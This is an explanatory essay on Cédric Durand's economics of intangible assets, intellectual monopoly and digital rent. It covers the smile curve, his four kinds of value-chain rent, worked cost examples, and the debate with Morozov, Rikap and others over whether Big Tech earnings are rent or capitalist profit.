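# Cédric Durand on intangible assets, intellectual monopoly and digital rent

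## What does Durand mean by intangible assets, intellectual monopoly and rent?

Cédric Durand is a French political economist who argues that the largest digital and brand-owning companies increasingly depend on rent. Rent here means the income a firm receives, beyond what competition would leave it, because it controls something others need and cannot easily replace. Land was the standard source of rent for centuries. Durand thinks software, data, designs, brands and organisational know-how now give their owners similar power over everyone who has to use them.

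Durand and Milberg (2019), in *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains*, use coffee as an example. A grower competes with many others to sell beans, whereas a company such as Nespresso owns a brand and the designs of its capsules and machines. Durand and Milberg argue that patents and branding keep growers in poorer countries from selling to the final consumer, and that the company collects a disproportionate share of the gain when sales expand. Growers need more land and labour to double the harvest, while the company can sell more capsules without having to invent them again.

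The University of Geneva's *Department members* page lists Durand as an associate professor in the department of history, economics and society. The New Institute's short biography, *Cédric Durand*, places him in the tradition of Marxism and of the French regulation school, which studies the institutions that sustain capitalist growth for a time. He wrote the 2019 article with William Milberg of the New School for Social Research in New York. He used its economics in his book *Technoféodalisme*, published in Paris in 2020 and in English in 2024 as *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-Feudalism*. His shorter book *Beyond Technofeudalism* (2026) grew out of lectures for the Institut La Boétie, a French think tank. Williams (2026), in a *Book review* for the site The Earthbound Report, describes it as a case for planning technology around social and environmental goals.

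### Assets without substance

Durand and Milberg follow the economist Carol Corrado and her co-authors (2012) in classing these as intangible assets: computerised information, technological know-how, artistic originals, designs and new products, brands, the training an employer provides, and the way a firm organises itself. These assets are non-financial, which rules out shares and bank deposits. They lack physical substance and are non-rival, and their owner can capture at least part of the benefit they bring.

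Because intangible assets have no physical substance, they aren't tied to a place, and a firm can transfer them abroad in a way it couldn't transfer a steelworks. Durand and Milberg note that Apple moved intellectual property and licensing rights to low-tax jurisdictions such as Ireland, which shielded its international income and part of its American income from tax.

A good is non-rival when one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else's. A technical drawing is non-rival because any number of workshops can cut parts from it at the same time, whereas only one can use a given lathe at a time.

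Appropriability is a matter of degree. An employer who pays for training loses it when the trained worker resigns, and a rival can study a shop's layout by walking through the door. Durand and Milberg retell a case from Ramioul and Van Hootegem (2015) in which a food-processing company moved its order handling from the Benelux countries to a new shared service centre. In the old offices, each customer had one contact for the whole order; in the new centre, each employee did a single subtask for several groups of customers. Container loads came out wrong and customs forms went missing because the process had depended on experienced workers' unwritten knowledge. Management responded by writing procedures down, standardising them and tracking errors with software. Durand and Milberg use the case to show how much information a scattered production process needs, but the company also turned know-how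 that could have left with its staff into something it could keep.

Intangible assets have existed for a long time. The German economist Friedrich List was already writing about "intellectual capital" in the mid-nineteenth century. According to Durand and Milberg, intangible assets spread everywhere in the two decades or so before 2019 because computing, communication and data storage became so cheap.

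A non-rival good yields rent only when its owner can exclude people from using it, and the right to stop copying may not be enough if users can switch to a substitute. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on a program that a million people want. If anyone may copy the program freely, its price falls to the cost of a copy, close to nothing, and the firm never recovers its outlay. If copyright stops the copying, but a rival could write an equally good program for the same money and users would happily switch, the firm can charge perhaps $11 a copy, which recovers the $10 million with an ordinary return. If users cannot switch, because their old files and their colleagues' files depend on the program, the firm can charge more. At $30 a copy, it takes in $19 million more than it would have under competition, and this extra income is rent.

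### Wages, profit and rent

A baker who leases a shop deals with all three kinds of income. The shop assistant receives wages for work. The landlord receives rent for control of the premises, whether or not the bread improves. The baker's profit from production is what remains after these payments and the cost of flour, energy and equipment. Under competition, the baker has to keep earning that profit, because other bakers will copy good bread and undercut high prices.

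A large company's accounts do not separate profit from rent. A software firm reports one profit figure, which may combine a return on good engineering with rent from captive customers.

In the interview that Velásquez (2025) published as *Desborde reaccionario del capitalismo*, Durand starts from the Marxist premise that labour produces value. He says that the digital sector creates little value and mostly appropriates what others have made. His example is an employee of a small or medium-sized firm that builds high-precision machinery. The employer exploits this worker in Marx's sense, by keeping the surplus that the work yields beyond wages, but then pays much of that surplus to larger companies for digital and other services.

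Durand uses the word rent in two senses. In the 2019 article it means a gain from market power, and the argument does not need a labour theory of value. The article leaves out some rents, including income from natural resources and from privileges that governments grant. In the book, as quoted in Darcillon's *Digital Serfs* (2023), the comparison with feudalism refers to the "rentier – i.e. non-productive – nature" of the way such firms capture value. A company that charges monopoly prices for a service it really does produce earns rent in the article's sense, but it is doubtful that it does in the book's sense. Much of the later dispute over feudalism stems from this difference.

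### Ricardo's landlord

Durand's term "rent" comes from David Ricardo, who set out a theory of land rent in 1817. Suppose three fields yield 100, 80 and 60 sacks of grain for the same labour and seed. While land like the best field is plentiful, nobody will pay to use it. Once a growing population needs grain from the 60-sack field too, the price of grain has to cover the cost of farming there. The best field then yields 40 sacks more than the farmer needs to cover the same costs, and because farmers compete for that field, its owner can charge all 40 as rent. The owner of the middle field can charge 20. Both landlords can collect rent without doing anything to raise the yield, because they own better land than the worst field in use.

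Durand and Milberg write that their "intangibles-differential rent" echoes this idea. Ricardo's fields differ in fertility, while the stages of making a product differ in how much cost per unit falls as output grows, with design or software falling faster than assembly. The resemblance is weaker than the name suggests, because Ricardo's fields grow the same grain and compete with one another, so the worst field in use determines the price and the size of every rent. Design and assembly are stages of one product and need each other. Without an equivalent of the worst field, how income is split between them probably depends on bargaining power.

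In the interview with Velásquez, Durand makes a different comparison with land. He says the points at which a firm can first capture data are extremely rare, and the companies that occupied them hold a monopoly comparable to the concentration of land. He adds that an industrial logic is also pushed to its extreme, because a database or an algorithm, once it exists, can serve another user at practically no cost. Ricardo's best field yields only 100 sacks, so the poorer fields stay in use, but a program that is slightly better than the others can serve the whole market, and the second-best may find no customers.

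### Monopoly with and without the law

Durand and Milberg take the term intellectual monopoly from Michele Boldrin and David Levine, economists who published a lecture against such monopoly in 2004. Boldrin and Levine define it as "the power of producers of ideas to control how their products are used". The Italian economist Ugo Pagano (2014) used the idea to describe a whole era, which he called "intellectual monopoly capitalism". He argues that monopoly used to rest on the skills a firm had concentrated in its machines and management, and that tighter property rights have added a legal monopoly over items of knowledge. An exclusive right to an idea also reaches further than ownership of a physical thing such as a fenced field, because it can bind people in many places at once. Pagano expects investment to slow as a result, much as the traditional theory of monopoly would predict.

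In Pagano's account, intellectual monopoly depends on legislation. Durand and Milberg accept this account but add that exclusive control over knowledge can also last where no patent or copyright protects it. They borrow the phrase "information rents" from Duncan Foley (2013) and use it for income that arises from economies of scale and network effects in intangible assets. They then argue that such assets tend towards natural monopoly, citing Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake's book on the economics of intangibles (2018), among others.

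A natural monopoly is a market with room for only one profitable producer. High initial costs push a market toward natural monopoly. If a firm spends F before it sells anything and c on each unit after that, the average cost of q units is F/q + c. With F at $100 million and c close to zero, a single firm with ten million customers spends about $10 per customer. If two firms split those customers evenly, each spends about $20 per customer, and whichever gains more customers can undercut the other.

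Network effects add to the pressure. A network effect is the gain in a service's value to each user as more people or firms join it. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful as more people have one. Scale lets the bigger firm produce more cheaply, and the network effect also makes its service better. Sunk costs add to the pressure too. These are costs that a firm cannot recover by selling the asset or putting it to another use. A failed railway cannot sell its tunnels to recover some of its money, as a failed airline can with its aircraft. A newcomer therefore may lose what it invests in competing with an incumbent that has already made its own investment and can afford to cut prices.

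Google is an example of how this can work without a central patent. Durand and Milberg quote a 2015 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that describes a feedback loop. People who like customised search results spend more time on Google's services, so Google gathers more data about them, which improves both the results and the advertising. A competitor can write a search engine, but it lacks the users whose behaviour would provide the data to make it good.

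Durand and Milberg acknowledge that, by 2019, numerous studies had already found these features in internet companies. They looked for them along a global value chain, the linked stages of making and selling a product, spread over firms in several countries. The theory of natural monopoly usually concerns rivals that sell the same thing, but they apply it to partners in a chain, where a lead firm organises the work and sets the terms, and suppliers depend on it to reach customers. Besides rent from legal protection, they identify rent from the information systems that hold a chain together, from costs falling unevenly along it, and from the data it generates. In the interview with Velásquez, Durand says the originality of his work lies in its stress on the structure of costs and the business strategy that goes with it.

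How governments can respond to a monopoly depends on its kind. Legislators can weaken patents and copyrights. Durand and Milberg remark that a natural monopoly calls for regulation rather than antitrust action, because splitting the firm would lose the advantages of size. Durand takes the same view of Google in the interview. He grants that breaking it up would reduce its power, but says users would get worse and more commercialised services. He would prefer a large monopoly under public control, or at least strict regulation.

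### The link to techno-feudalism

The 2019 article does not use the feudal comparison. In *Scouting capital's frontiers*, Durand (2022) presents a version of the techno-feudal hypothesis in which control over the means of coordinating economic life generates income that tends to replace profit from production and sales. Under this hypothesis, once such appropriation exceeds ordinary capitalist exploitation, the system will no longer be capitalist, and he leaves open whether this has already happened. Durand (2025) explains in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* that the feudal comparison refers to relations of dependence, a blurred boundary between economics and politics, and a predatory logic of extending control.

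Intellectual monopoly is the economic mechanism in this hypothesis. It explains how control over knowledge can bring in money and why a few firms end up with most of it. The mechanism alone can't show how large this income is relative to ordinary profit, which has to be measured. A drug company can collect rent on a patent for twenty years without governing anyone, so the political half of the comparison also needs separate support.

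## How does control of intangible assets let a firm collect rent?

Stan Shih, the founder of the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, used a curve in 1996 to explain the difficulties of his country's electronics industry. The stages of making a product run from left to right, from research and design through assembly to marketing and after-sales service. The height of the curve shows each stage's share of the value added. The curve is high at both ends and low in the middle, so economists call it the smile curve.

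A stage's value added is its sales revenue minus what it pays other firms for parts and services. This includes wages as well as profit, so the high value added at the two ends may partly reflect well-paid engineers and marketing staff. The economist Richard Baldwin also offers wages as a reason for the low middle. When a company moves assembly to a lower-wage country, assembly costs less, and its share of the value added falls even if nobody's bargaining power has changed.

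Durand and Milberg think bargaining power has changed too. As more developing countries entered simple manufacturing, lead firms could make suppliers compete for orders, while the suppliers still faced a small group of large buyers. That competition pushes the middle of the curve down. Durand and Milberg's own argument is that intellectual monopoly pushes the two ends up. They cite Chen, Los and Timmer (2018), who found that intangible assets accounted for a growing share of the value of final products from 2000 onward. These assets were increasingly concentrated in distribution in chains led by retailers and brands, and in the stages before final production in chains led by manufacturers. This fits the argument, but an ordinary return on research or advertising would also raise the ends of the curve.

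### Patents, copyrights and trademarks

Legal IP rent comes from the right to stop others copying, which lets the owner supply the product alone or charge for a licence. Durand and Milberg describe this as artificial rationing of knowledge. Their examples are drug patents, software copyright and the trademarks of Nike and Louis Vuitton. Durand (2020), in *Techno-féodalisme*, adds "patent trolls", companies that hold patents only to charge other firms for using the ideas. They are perhaps the purest case, because they earn money only from the right to stop others.

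The United States tightened its intellectual property law considerably in the 1980s. In *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems*, Rikap (2022) emphasizes the Bayh-Dole Act, which let institutions patent the results of publicly funded research and license them exclusively to private firms. Other acts imposed harsher penalties for infringement and extended protection to software, living beings and architectural work.

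American producers of software, music, videos and drugs then wanted similar rules abroad, because new technology had made their products cheap to copy. According to Durand and Milberg, these producers persuaded the American government to threaten developing countries with trade sanctions, and recruited business associations in Europe and Japan as allies. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 included a chapter on intellectual property. A year later the World Trade Organization adopted TRIPS, an agreement that set minimum standards for its members.

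TRIPS required patents for inventions but didn't define an invention, which left governments considerable room to decide what could be patented. India, for example, refused patents on new uses of known compounds. Rich countries responded by writing stricter terms into bilateral and regional trade deals and investment treaties, which didn't need the agreement of the whole WTO. China used the flexibility in WTO rules for its industrial development, but in 2014 and 2015 it too signed agreements with Australia, Switzerland and South Korea that included full chapters on intellectual property.

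Durand and Milberg argue that stricter intellectual property rights and global value chains helped each other grow. A company that has a machine made abroad must give its supplier drawings, specifications and know-how, and the supplier may become a competitor. Selling a finished machine abroad reveals little by comparison, since a rival has to take it apart and work out how to copy it. Enforceable patents make it safer to move production abroad, so firms that wanted to offshore lobbied for stricter rules. Rick White, who headed the American lobby group TechNet, said in 2004 that executives would not move work offshore unless they were sure they could protect their intellectual property.

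The studies Durand and Milberg review support part of this account. Several found that stronger rights go together with more trade, especially with imports into countries whose firms are good at imitation. There is less evidence of the promised benefits for poorer countries. Sweet and Eterovic Maggio (2015) compared 94 countries between 1965 and 2005 and found that, in developing countries, stricter rights had either no significant effect on the sophistication of exports or, more often, a negative one. The trade economist Dani Rodrik argued in 2018 that the rules amount to a transfer of rents from poor countries to rich ones, unless patents in developing countries stimulate an implausible amount of innovation worldwide.

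Payments for the use of intellectual property give some idea of who benefits. In 2016 industrialised countries received $323 billion in such payments from abroad, against $3 billion for low- and middle-income countries. The United States received 38.4% of the world total in 2015. By then China's patent office had been receiving more applications than any other for several years, so the gap between countries may have changed since 2016.

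Part of the $323 billion pays for research and would be needed even under competition, so not all of it is rent. The figure also omits the rent a company collects in the price of its own goods, as Nike does when it sells a shoe under its trademark. It shows who received the money, not who paid it. Firms in rich countries license a lot from one another, so poor countries probably paid only a fraction of the sum. Transfers of rights to low-tax countries, like Apple's to Ireland, make the figure even harder to interpret.

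### Apple without factories

Apple gave up its factory in Fountain, Colorado, in 1996 and its factory in Elk Grove, California, in 2004. Other companies now make its devices, mostly in China. Durand and Milberg treat Apple as the model case of vertical natural monopoly rent.

The parts of a product are worth more together than apart. Suppose the makers of a phone's parts could sell them separately for $200, and the finished phone sells for $500. The extra $300 exists only because the parts fit together, arrive on time and reach a buyer who wants them. Somebody has to set the standards, track the stocks and check the quality, which takes information systems and management know-how that cost a lot to build but little to extend to another batch. These systems are also a sunk cost, because a company designs them for a particular network of factories and shops, and they would lose much of their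 value elsewhere. It makes little sense to build them twice for the same chain. If the coordinating firm can replace any one supplier, but no supplier can replace the coordinating firm, that firm can keep most of the $300.

Apple's treatment of suppliers shows what this position allows. When the company asks for a quote on a part such as a touchscreen, it demands the supplier's estimates of material costs, labour costs and expected profit. A buyer with that information knows roughly the lowest price the supplier will accept. Rikap recounts that when Apple changed the iPhone's screen a few weeks before a launch, managers at Foxconn, its main contractor, woke workers in the middle of the night to meet the new requirements.

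Durand and Milberg think that several firms can share the coordination of a chain. Foxconn organises part of the supply of electronics, as Yue Yuen does in footwear. Around 2000, when carmakers were merging, parts makers such as Bosch, Valeo and Delphi took over the design and engineering of whole systems and improved their position relative to the car brands. Software companies such as SAP and Oracle have some influence over many chains at once, because their programs prescribe how customers organise work. On this account, a firm's share of the gains depends on how much it contributes to holding the chain together.

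The term natural monopoly is a bit misleading here. There may be room for only one coordinator within Apple's chain, but a screen manufacturer that can sell to other phone makers' chains has an alternative to accepting Apple's terms. The rent therefore depends on how much it costs suppliers to switch chains, which Durand and Milberg do not estimate. It is also hard to say how much of Apple's income comes from coordination, because the company has patents, a famous brand and its own operating system.

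### Why Walmart learns more than its suppliers

Coordinating a chain also produces data, which whoever runs the information system collects. Durand and Milberg's main example is Walmart, which at the time of their sources recorded about a million transactions an hour from 245 million customers. It also received logistical and operational data from more than 17,500 suppliers. An analytics centre at its Arkansas headquarters, called the Data Café, combined these records with about 200 streams of information, including weather reports and social media. Staff from any department could bring a question there and get an answer from a statistical query within seconds.

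Suppliers benefit as well, because Walmart lets them see the sales records of their own products. But a yoghurt maker whose sales drop by a tenth in one week can't tell from its own figures whether shoppers bought a rival's yoghurt, switched to ice cream because of the heat, or stayed at home. Walmart can compare these possibilities because it has every supplier's sales records, and it also knows about its suppliers' production plans, product design and packaging. With 17,500 suppliers, it could compare the sales of about 153 million pairs of suppliers, while a supplier that sees only its own sales can compare none. Most of these comparisons, such as tyres with yoghurt, are useless, but only the firm with all the records can find out which ones matter.

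Data-driven innovation rent arises when a firm's advantage in data reinforces itself, much as Google's does. The firm with the fullest records finds weaknesses and tests improvements sooner, which brings it more business and more data. Durand and Milberg connect this with a pattern economists call Schumpeter Mark II, after the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which established firms innovate by building on what they have accumulated. In the contrasting pattern, newcomers with new ideas displace the old firms.

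Firms often negotiate over who gets the data. Siemens puts sensors in the machines it sells for factories, power stations and hospitals, and Joe Kaeser, then its chief executive, called manufacturing and engineering data "the holy grail of innovation". He also warned that suppliers or customers who held the data might cut a company out. A factory owner has good reason to share enough data for Siemens to predict a breakdown, but to withhold what the machine is making. Walmart's suppliers seem to have much less choice, probably more because of bargaining power than because of the technology.

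The Walmart case clearly shows unequal access, but not how many improvements the data led to or how much money they brought in. Rikap offers evidence on a later step, the ownership of results. She mapped the organisations that most often co-wrote scientific papers with Amazon's researchers in 2018 and 2019. She reports that Amazon works with thousands of organisations but hardly ever shares ownership of its patents with them. This suggests that Amazon keeps most of the gains from joint research, though a co-author of a paper has not necessarily helped to invent what Amazon patents.

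### A worked example of unequal costs

Durand and Milberg's most original category is intangibles-differential rent. It arises because, as a value chain's output grows, average cost falls much faster in the stages that depend on intangible assets. In a coffee chain, for example, it falls much faster for selling capsules than for growing coffee. A firm can collect this rent without secrecy or control over suppliers.

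In this invented example, design costs a fixed 900 plus 1 per unit, and assembly costs a fixed 100 plus 9 per unit. The buyer pays each stage 10 per unit.

| | Design | Assembly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income at 100 units | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total cost at 100 units | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gain at 100 units | 0 | 0 |
| Income at 1,000 units | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total cost at 1,000 units | 1,900 | 9,100 |
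| Gain at 1,000 units | 8,100 | 900 |

Both stages break even at 100 units. Beyond that, each extra unit adds 9 to the designer's gain and 1 to the assembler's, so the designer gets nine-tenths of the gain from growth without raising its price or improving the design.

The result depends on the price of design staying at 10. At 1,000 units the average cost of design is 1.9, so a rival that can produce an equally good design for the same outlay could charge 5 and still make a large profit. Competition between the two would push the price towards 1.9. At that price, the designer earns 1,900, which just covers its cost, and the buyer gets the gain of 8,100. Scale therefore yields lasting rent only if something keeps rivals out.

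A patent or a popular brand could keep rivals out, and so could sunk costs. If two designers split the market at a price of 1.9, each sells 500 units and takes in 950 but spends 1,400, including 900 up front. Each loses 450, and one will eventually have to leave. A rival that could not recover its 900 on leaving may foresee this and never enter, which would let the first designer keep charging well above 1.9.

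Durand and Milberg infer from their cost curves that the firms with the intangible assets will receive a disproportionate share of the gains. The curves can show that these firms have more to gain from growth, but whether they keep the gain depends on barriers of the kind that the other three rents describe. The differential may therefore be better understood as enlarging those rents than as a separate source of income. For example, Walmart and Amazon, whose rivalry Durand and Milberg use to illustrate scale, can both spread the cost of websites and logistics over enormous sales, but as long as they compete for the same shoppers, some of the saving should end up in lower prices.

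### Four rents in one company

Durand and Milberg call the four processes distinct but "partially overlapping and cumulative". They give Apple as an example of both vertical natural monopoly rent and intangibles-differential rent, and Nike as an example of both legal IP rent and intangibles-differential rent. They classify and illustrate these rents but do not measure their size. Measuring Apple's coordination rent would require estimating what Apple would earn with the same patents and brand if its suppliers could easily sell through another company.

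Durand and Milberg say that rents from intellectual assets have become a larger share of all rents in value chains. Their closest evidence is the ratio of intangible to tangible assets in company accounts, which rose between 2000 and 2015 in both rich and developing countries. The ratio was higher in rich countries, and the gap widened. But those accounts count goodwill as an intangible asset. Goodwill is the amount a company paid for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets, so a wave of takeovers can raise the ratio without any new software or designs. Even a perfect count would only show where firms hold intangible assets, and a firm can own a lot of software that earns it no rent.

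### From supply chains to platforms

In his book, Durand keeps the classification but changes some of the names. Vertical natural monopoly rent becomes a "toll" on integration, and data-driven innovation rent becomes dynamic innovation rent. He then applies the same economics to digital platforms such as Amazon's marketplace or Google's search engine, which connect large numbers of users.

Each of the four rents has a counterpart on platforms, although Durand does not go through them one by one. Copyright protects a platform's software, but he thinks such rights often just consolidate a position that a firm already holds. The rent from integration becomes the price of reaching the people on the other side of the platform. Contretemps' *Coordonner pour dominer*, a review of the book in a French online journal, stresses that buyers and sellers who would never have heard of one another depend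 on Amazon to meet. The reviewer attributes Amazon's power to this position where information flows cross, and sees no fixed proportion between the cost of the coordination and its usefulness. The cost advantage of intangible assets is also greater on a platform, which can add a user without manufacturing anything. Users supply data as they search and shop, much as Walmart's suppliers do when they fill an order.

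Durand explicitly linked chains and platforms in 2022. Walmart's information system collects data on a supplier's stock levels, and those data determine the supplier's future orders. A navigation service creates a similar loop by recording a driver's journey while guiding the driver. Durand compares the income from controlling such a loop to a road toll, since users give money or data for access rather than buying a product they can take elsewhere.

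The book gives two reasons why rivals struggle to compete with established platforms. One is that places to collect data are scarce, and Durand likens them to oil wells. Oil from Saudi Arabia costs about $4 a barrel to extract and oil from the tar sands of Alberta about $40, so a latecomer to the oil industry is at a disadvantage. In car manufacturing the latecomer may have the advantage, because a new plant can use better technology than the old ones. The digital economy is more like oil, because latecomers find only the less productive sources of data left. An established firm can profit even from a poor source by combining it with the data it already has.

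Durand's example is Siri, the voice assistant. A research institute linked to Stanford University developed it with money from the American defence department. A start-up briefly ran it in 2010, and Apple bought it within months. Durand argues that Siri was worth more inside Apple, where it could draw on other services and data, than it could have been alone. If he is right, large firms will tend to buy promising start-ups even when they are not trying to suppress a competitor.

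His other answer is that leaving is difficult. A person can do without the big platforms but will be somewhat socially isolated. Leaving is harder for a business, since it may be unable to take its data along and its staff and customers are used to the old system. Durand likens this to a medieval peasant, who could flee the lord's estate but had to survive the journey and clear new land. The comparison seems to fit a merchant that finds nearly all its customers through Amazon better than a shopper who can open another website in a few seconds.

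Neither barrier is permanent. Durand concedes that digital markets remain open to challenge and that established firms have to keep investing, though he thinks scale is an almost insurmountable obstacle for smaller companies. MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006 and benefited from network effects, but Facebook still displaced it. These effects then worked against MySpace, because each person who left gave the others less reason to stay.

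## Are the digital giants' earnings rent or ordinary capitalist profit?

It isn't obvious that companies such as Facebook live on rent if they have to keep investing to stay ahead. Evgeny Morozov, who wrote *The Net Delusion* (2011), made this objection to Durand in 2022 and repeated it in the French monthly *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025. The two also debated in Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025).

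### The case for ordinary profit

Ricardo's landlord can collect rent without spending anything, but Alphabet and Amazon were already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on research and development when Morozov first wrote about this question, and he asked why lazy rentiers would do that. By 2025 he could also point to the $320 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to invest in AI infrastructure in a single year.

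The figure for 2026 is more than twice as large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending at $720–740 billion, including non-AI spending such as Amazon's warehouses. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar total and describes it as nearly three times the level of two years earlier. According to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Landlords don't usually invest more than their operations bring in.

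Morozov adds that these companies fight price wars over AI services and sell other firms what they need to produce. He compares cloud services, which let customers use computers and software in someone else's data centre, to Siemens's industrial equipment. A manufacturer may pay Siemens for a machine and Amazon for the computing power that schedules its work, and it is hard to see why the payment to Amazon should count as tribute if the payment to Siemens counts as profit.

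Morozov makes a similar point about Google. The search engine depends on an index of web pages that is expensive to build, but the pages still belong to their publishers, and another rich company could index them too. It also doesn't matter much to Morozov that Google needs few workers for its size. Marx held that a capitalist with no employees would still earn a profit, drawn from the surplus that workers produce elsewhere in the economy.

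Morozov also objects that capitalism has always relied on conquest, unfree labour, monopoly and favours from governments, so finding them in Silicon Valley doesn't show that capitalism is ending. He fears that calling these abuses feudal makes ordinary capitalism look better than it is.

### Tolls and castles

In his 2022 reply to Morozov, Durand pointed out that Google and Facebook earn their money from advertisers who want to reach their users. He compared this income to a road toll and to the levy a medieval lord imposed.

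Durand borrows the idea of the levy from the historian Guy Bois, who defined feudalism as small individual production combined with a levy that lords enforced by political power. Durand is interested only in the levy, and accepts that small individual production doesn't fit the present at all, since people now depend on one another's work more than ever.

A toll is not necessarily rent, however. Suppose a bridge costs $100 million to build and $2 million a year to maintain, and investors could earn 8% elsewhere. The owner has to collect $10 million a year to make the bridge worth building. If drivers have no other way across and the owner collects $30 million, $20 million of it is rent. A platform might earn rent in the same way, but showing that it does requires working out what the platform cost to build and run, and whether its users have an alternative.

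Durand also explains the investment. Companies that hope to become intellectual monopolists invest in intangible assets that give them control over other people's activity, and they can reinvest the income this control brings in. They also need data centres and cables to process the world's data. In December 2025, Durand added that feudal lords had competed too, through costly fortifications, military campaigns and lavish parties. Heavy spending and fierce rivalry therefore don't prove that firms are competing to produce more cheaply.

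Durand is right that heavy investment can serve to extract rent, as a lord's castle did. But a data centre may also contribute to production, for example by running a hospital's records, whereas a castle did nothing for the peasants' harvest. Because the same building can serve both production and control, the amount spent on it tells us little about whether the earnings are rent. Prices are better evidence, because a firm that collects rent can keep them well above cost. The price wars Morozov cites therefore support his case for ordinary capitalist profit, unless the companies are cutting prices only until weaker rivals give up.

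### When would capitalism be over?

Durand's test for the end of capitalism is whether appropriation exceeds exploitation. He admitted in 2022 that the statistics and methods needed to test the mechanisms of intellectual monopoly did not yet exist.

The test is ambiguous, so better statistics might not settle the question. If labour produces value, as Durand assumes, the money that digital companies appropriate must come from somebody's work. Suppose the employees of several machine builders produce a surplus of $100 million beyond their wages. Their employers pay $60 million of it to software and cloud companies in excess charges and keep $40 million. The software and cloud companies then appropriate more than the employers keep, so Durand could say the threshold has been crossed. But all $100 million came from wage labour, and Morozov could accept these figures and still call the arrangement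 capitalism.

Durand sets a further condition that is easier to check. For him, a change of system requires a general retreat from production as the source of owners' surplus. A single country may turn from production to finance without any return to feudalism, as the Dutch Republic did after its seventeenth-century boom. Its moneyed families contributed to England's industrialisation and profited from it, so capitalism was still advancing elsewhere. Weak investment in Europe and America would therefore not establish a change of system if factories were going up in Asia.

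### Rikap's active rentier

Rikap (2023), in *Capitalism as Usual?*, agrees with Morozov that the digital giants invest because they have to, and with Durand that they collect rent. Rikap, an economist who has written with Durand, calls the intellectual monopolist "a proactive rentier". In the older pattern, an innovator earned extra income until competitors copied the invention. A digital monopolist uses its data and research to produce the next advance before competitors catch up, so a temporary advantage becomes permanent, though it has to keep investing to hold on to the monopoly.

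This also weakens the comparison with Siemens. A manufacturer that buys a machine can take it apart and learn from it. Rikap points out that cloud customers pay to use software without seeing its code, and that when the software learns from data, their use improves it for the owner. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 65% of the cloud market in 2023, but three large sellers can still compete hard on price, so the figure alone doesn't prove they charge too much.

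Rikap finds that Microsoft, like Amazon, rarely shares ownership of its patents. Between 2012 and 2021, its staff wrote 13,343 of their 15,170 scientific publications with outside organisations, but the company shared only 518 of its 35,233 patents. As with Amazon, the joint papers and the patents may concern different work.

Pagano claims that intellectual monopoly slows investment. Rikap adds that this can happen in the wider economy even while the monopolist itself invests a great deal. Innovations usually raise growth when other firms adopt and adapt them and learn enough to make their own improvements, and monopoly interrupts that process. Rikap also blames idle money. Microsoft's cash and short-term investments, for example, equalled 95% of its revenue in 2020 and 78% in 2021.

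The complaint about idle money now looks weak, because by the autumn of 2026 several of these companies had to work out how to pay for all their data centres, and some were borrowing to do it. The argument about learning has held up better, because a company can build data centres very quickly and still keep competitors from understanding what runs in them.

Asked whether this is capitalism as usual, Rikap answers "Certainly not". But she doesn't describe a complete break either, since employers still exploit labour, and she doesn't call the system feudal. Her position seems more defensible than Durand's hypothesis, because it requires only that a few firms have gained unusual power over others, not that appropriation has overtaken exploitation across the whole economy.

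### Rent as part of capitalism

Other Marxists think the choice between rent and profit is a false one. Saito and Sasaki quote a notebook from about 1878 in which Marx discusses monopolies outside agriculture. The extra profit disappears if competitors can eventually invest in the same business, but becomes fixed as rent if they can't. Marx's example of a natural monopoly was the railway.

Heavy investment is compatible with rent, contrary to what Morozov suggests. Railway companies spent immense sums laying track and could still charge monopoly prices wherever no other line ran. They also grew up alongside industrial capitalism, so a large income from rent does not mean that capitalism has ended. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* cites a February 2026 estimate that the four companies would spend $670 billion that year. That was 2.1% of American GDP, a slightly larger share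 than the country spent on building railways in the 1850s.

Saito and Sasaki find Morozov's criticism of techno-feudalism largely convincing, but complain that he lumps different kinds of appropriation together. They think the spending on data centres mainly serves to lock in users, extract data and enclose knowledge, but they don't measure how much of it does. Their definition of rent requires a resource that money can't reproduce, or can reproduce only with great difficulty, and they concede that a newcomer could in principle build another platform. On their account, digital rent lasts only as long as start-up costs and network effects keep newcomers out.

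Smyrnaios (2026) also objects to the techno-feudal thesis in *Beyond techno-feudalism*, though he considers Durand's version more rigorous than that of Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, who says capitalism has already been replaced. Smyrnaios accepts that rent-seeking has grown at the expense of productive investment, that digital monopolies are larger than ever and that their ties to governments have strengthened. He prefers to call the result "digital imperialism" because he sees it as a phase of capitalism in which monopolies, the state and the military work closely together and great powers compete.

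In France the choice of words has political consequences. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of the left-wing party La France insoumise, has called Durand one of his movement's key intellectual references. In *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism*, published in English in September 2026, Delamangue objects that the movement replaces the Marxists' working class with "the people". If digital companies levy a toll on everyone, a broad alliance against them makes sense and might include the owners of machine-building firms. But if profit still comes mainly from exploitation at work, those owners are opponents. The economist Frédéric Lordon also fears that the feudal hypothesis will lead the left to oppose one form of capitalism instead of capitalism itself.

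Durand had replied to this kind of worry in 2022 with a version of Pascal's wager. He argued that the older criticism of capitalism still stands if his hypothesis is wrong, and that the left will have the concepts it needs if the hypothesis is right. The wager doesn't account for the harm of choosing the wrong allies.

### Are the profits as unusual as they look?

Durand cites the economists Leila Davis and Joao Paulo de Souza, who found that in the 1970s an American firm at the 90th percentile of profitability made 2.1 times the profit of the median firm. By 2017 the ratio was more than six, and most of the increase came after 2000. One would expect this increase if a few firms were collecting more and more rent.

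But Durand concedes that the widening disappears once financial and intangible assets are included. For example, a software company that earns $20 million with $50 million of buildings and equipment has a return of 40%, while a parts maker that earns $10 million with $100 million of equipment has a return of 10%. If the software company also has $150 million in cash, programs and businesses it has bought, its return on all its assets is also 10%, so the gap may have come from leaving out most of its capital.

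In a related argument, the economists Nicolas Crouzet and Janice Eberly attribute much of the weak spending on buildings and equipment since 2000 to the rise of intangible capital. If companies are writing software instead of building factories, low physical investment doesn't mean they have stopped investing.

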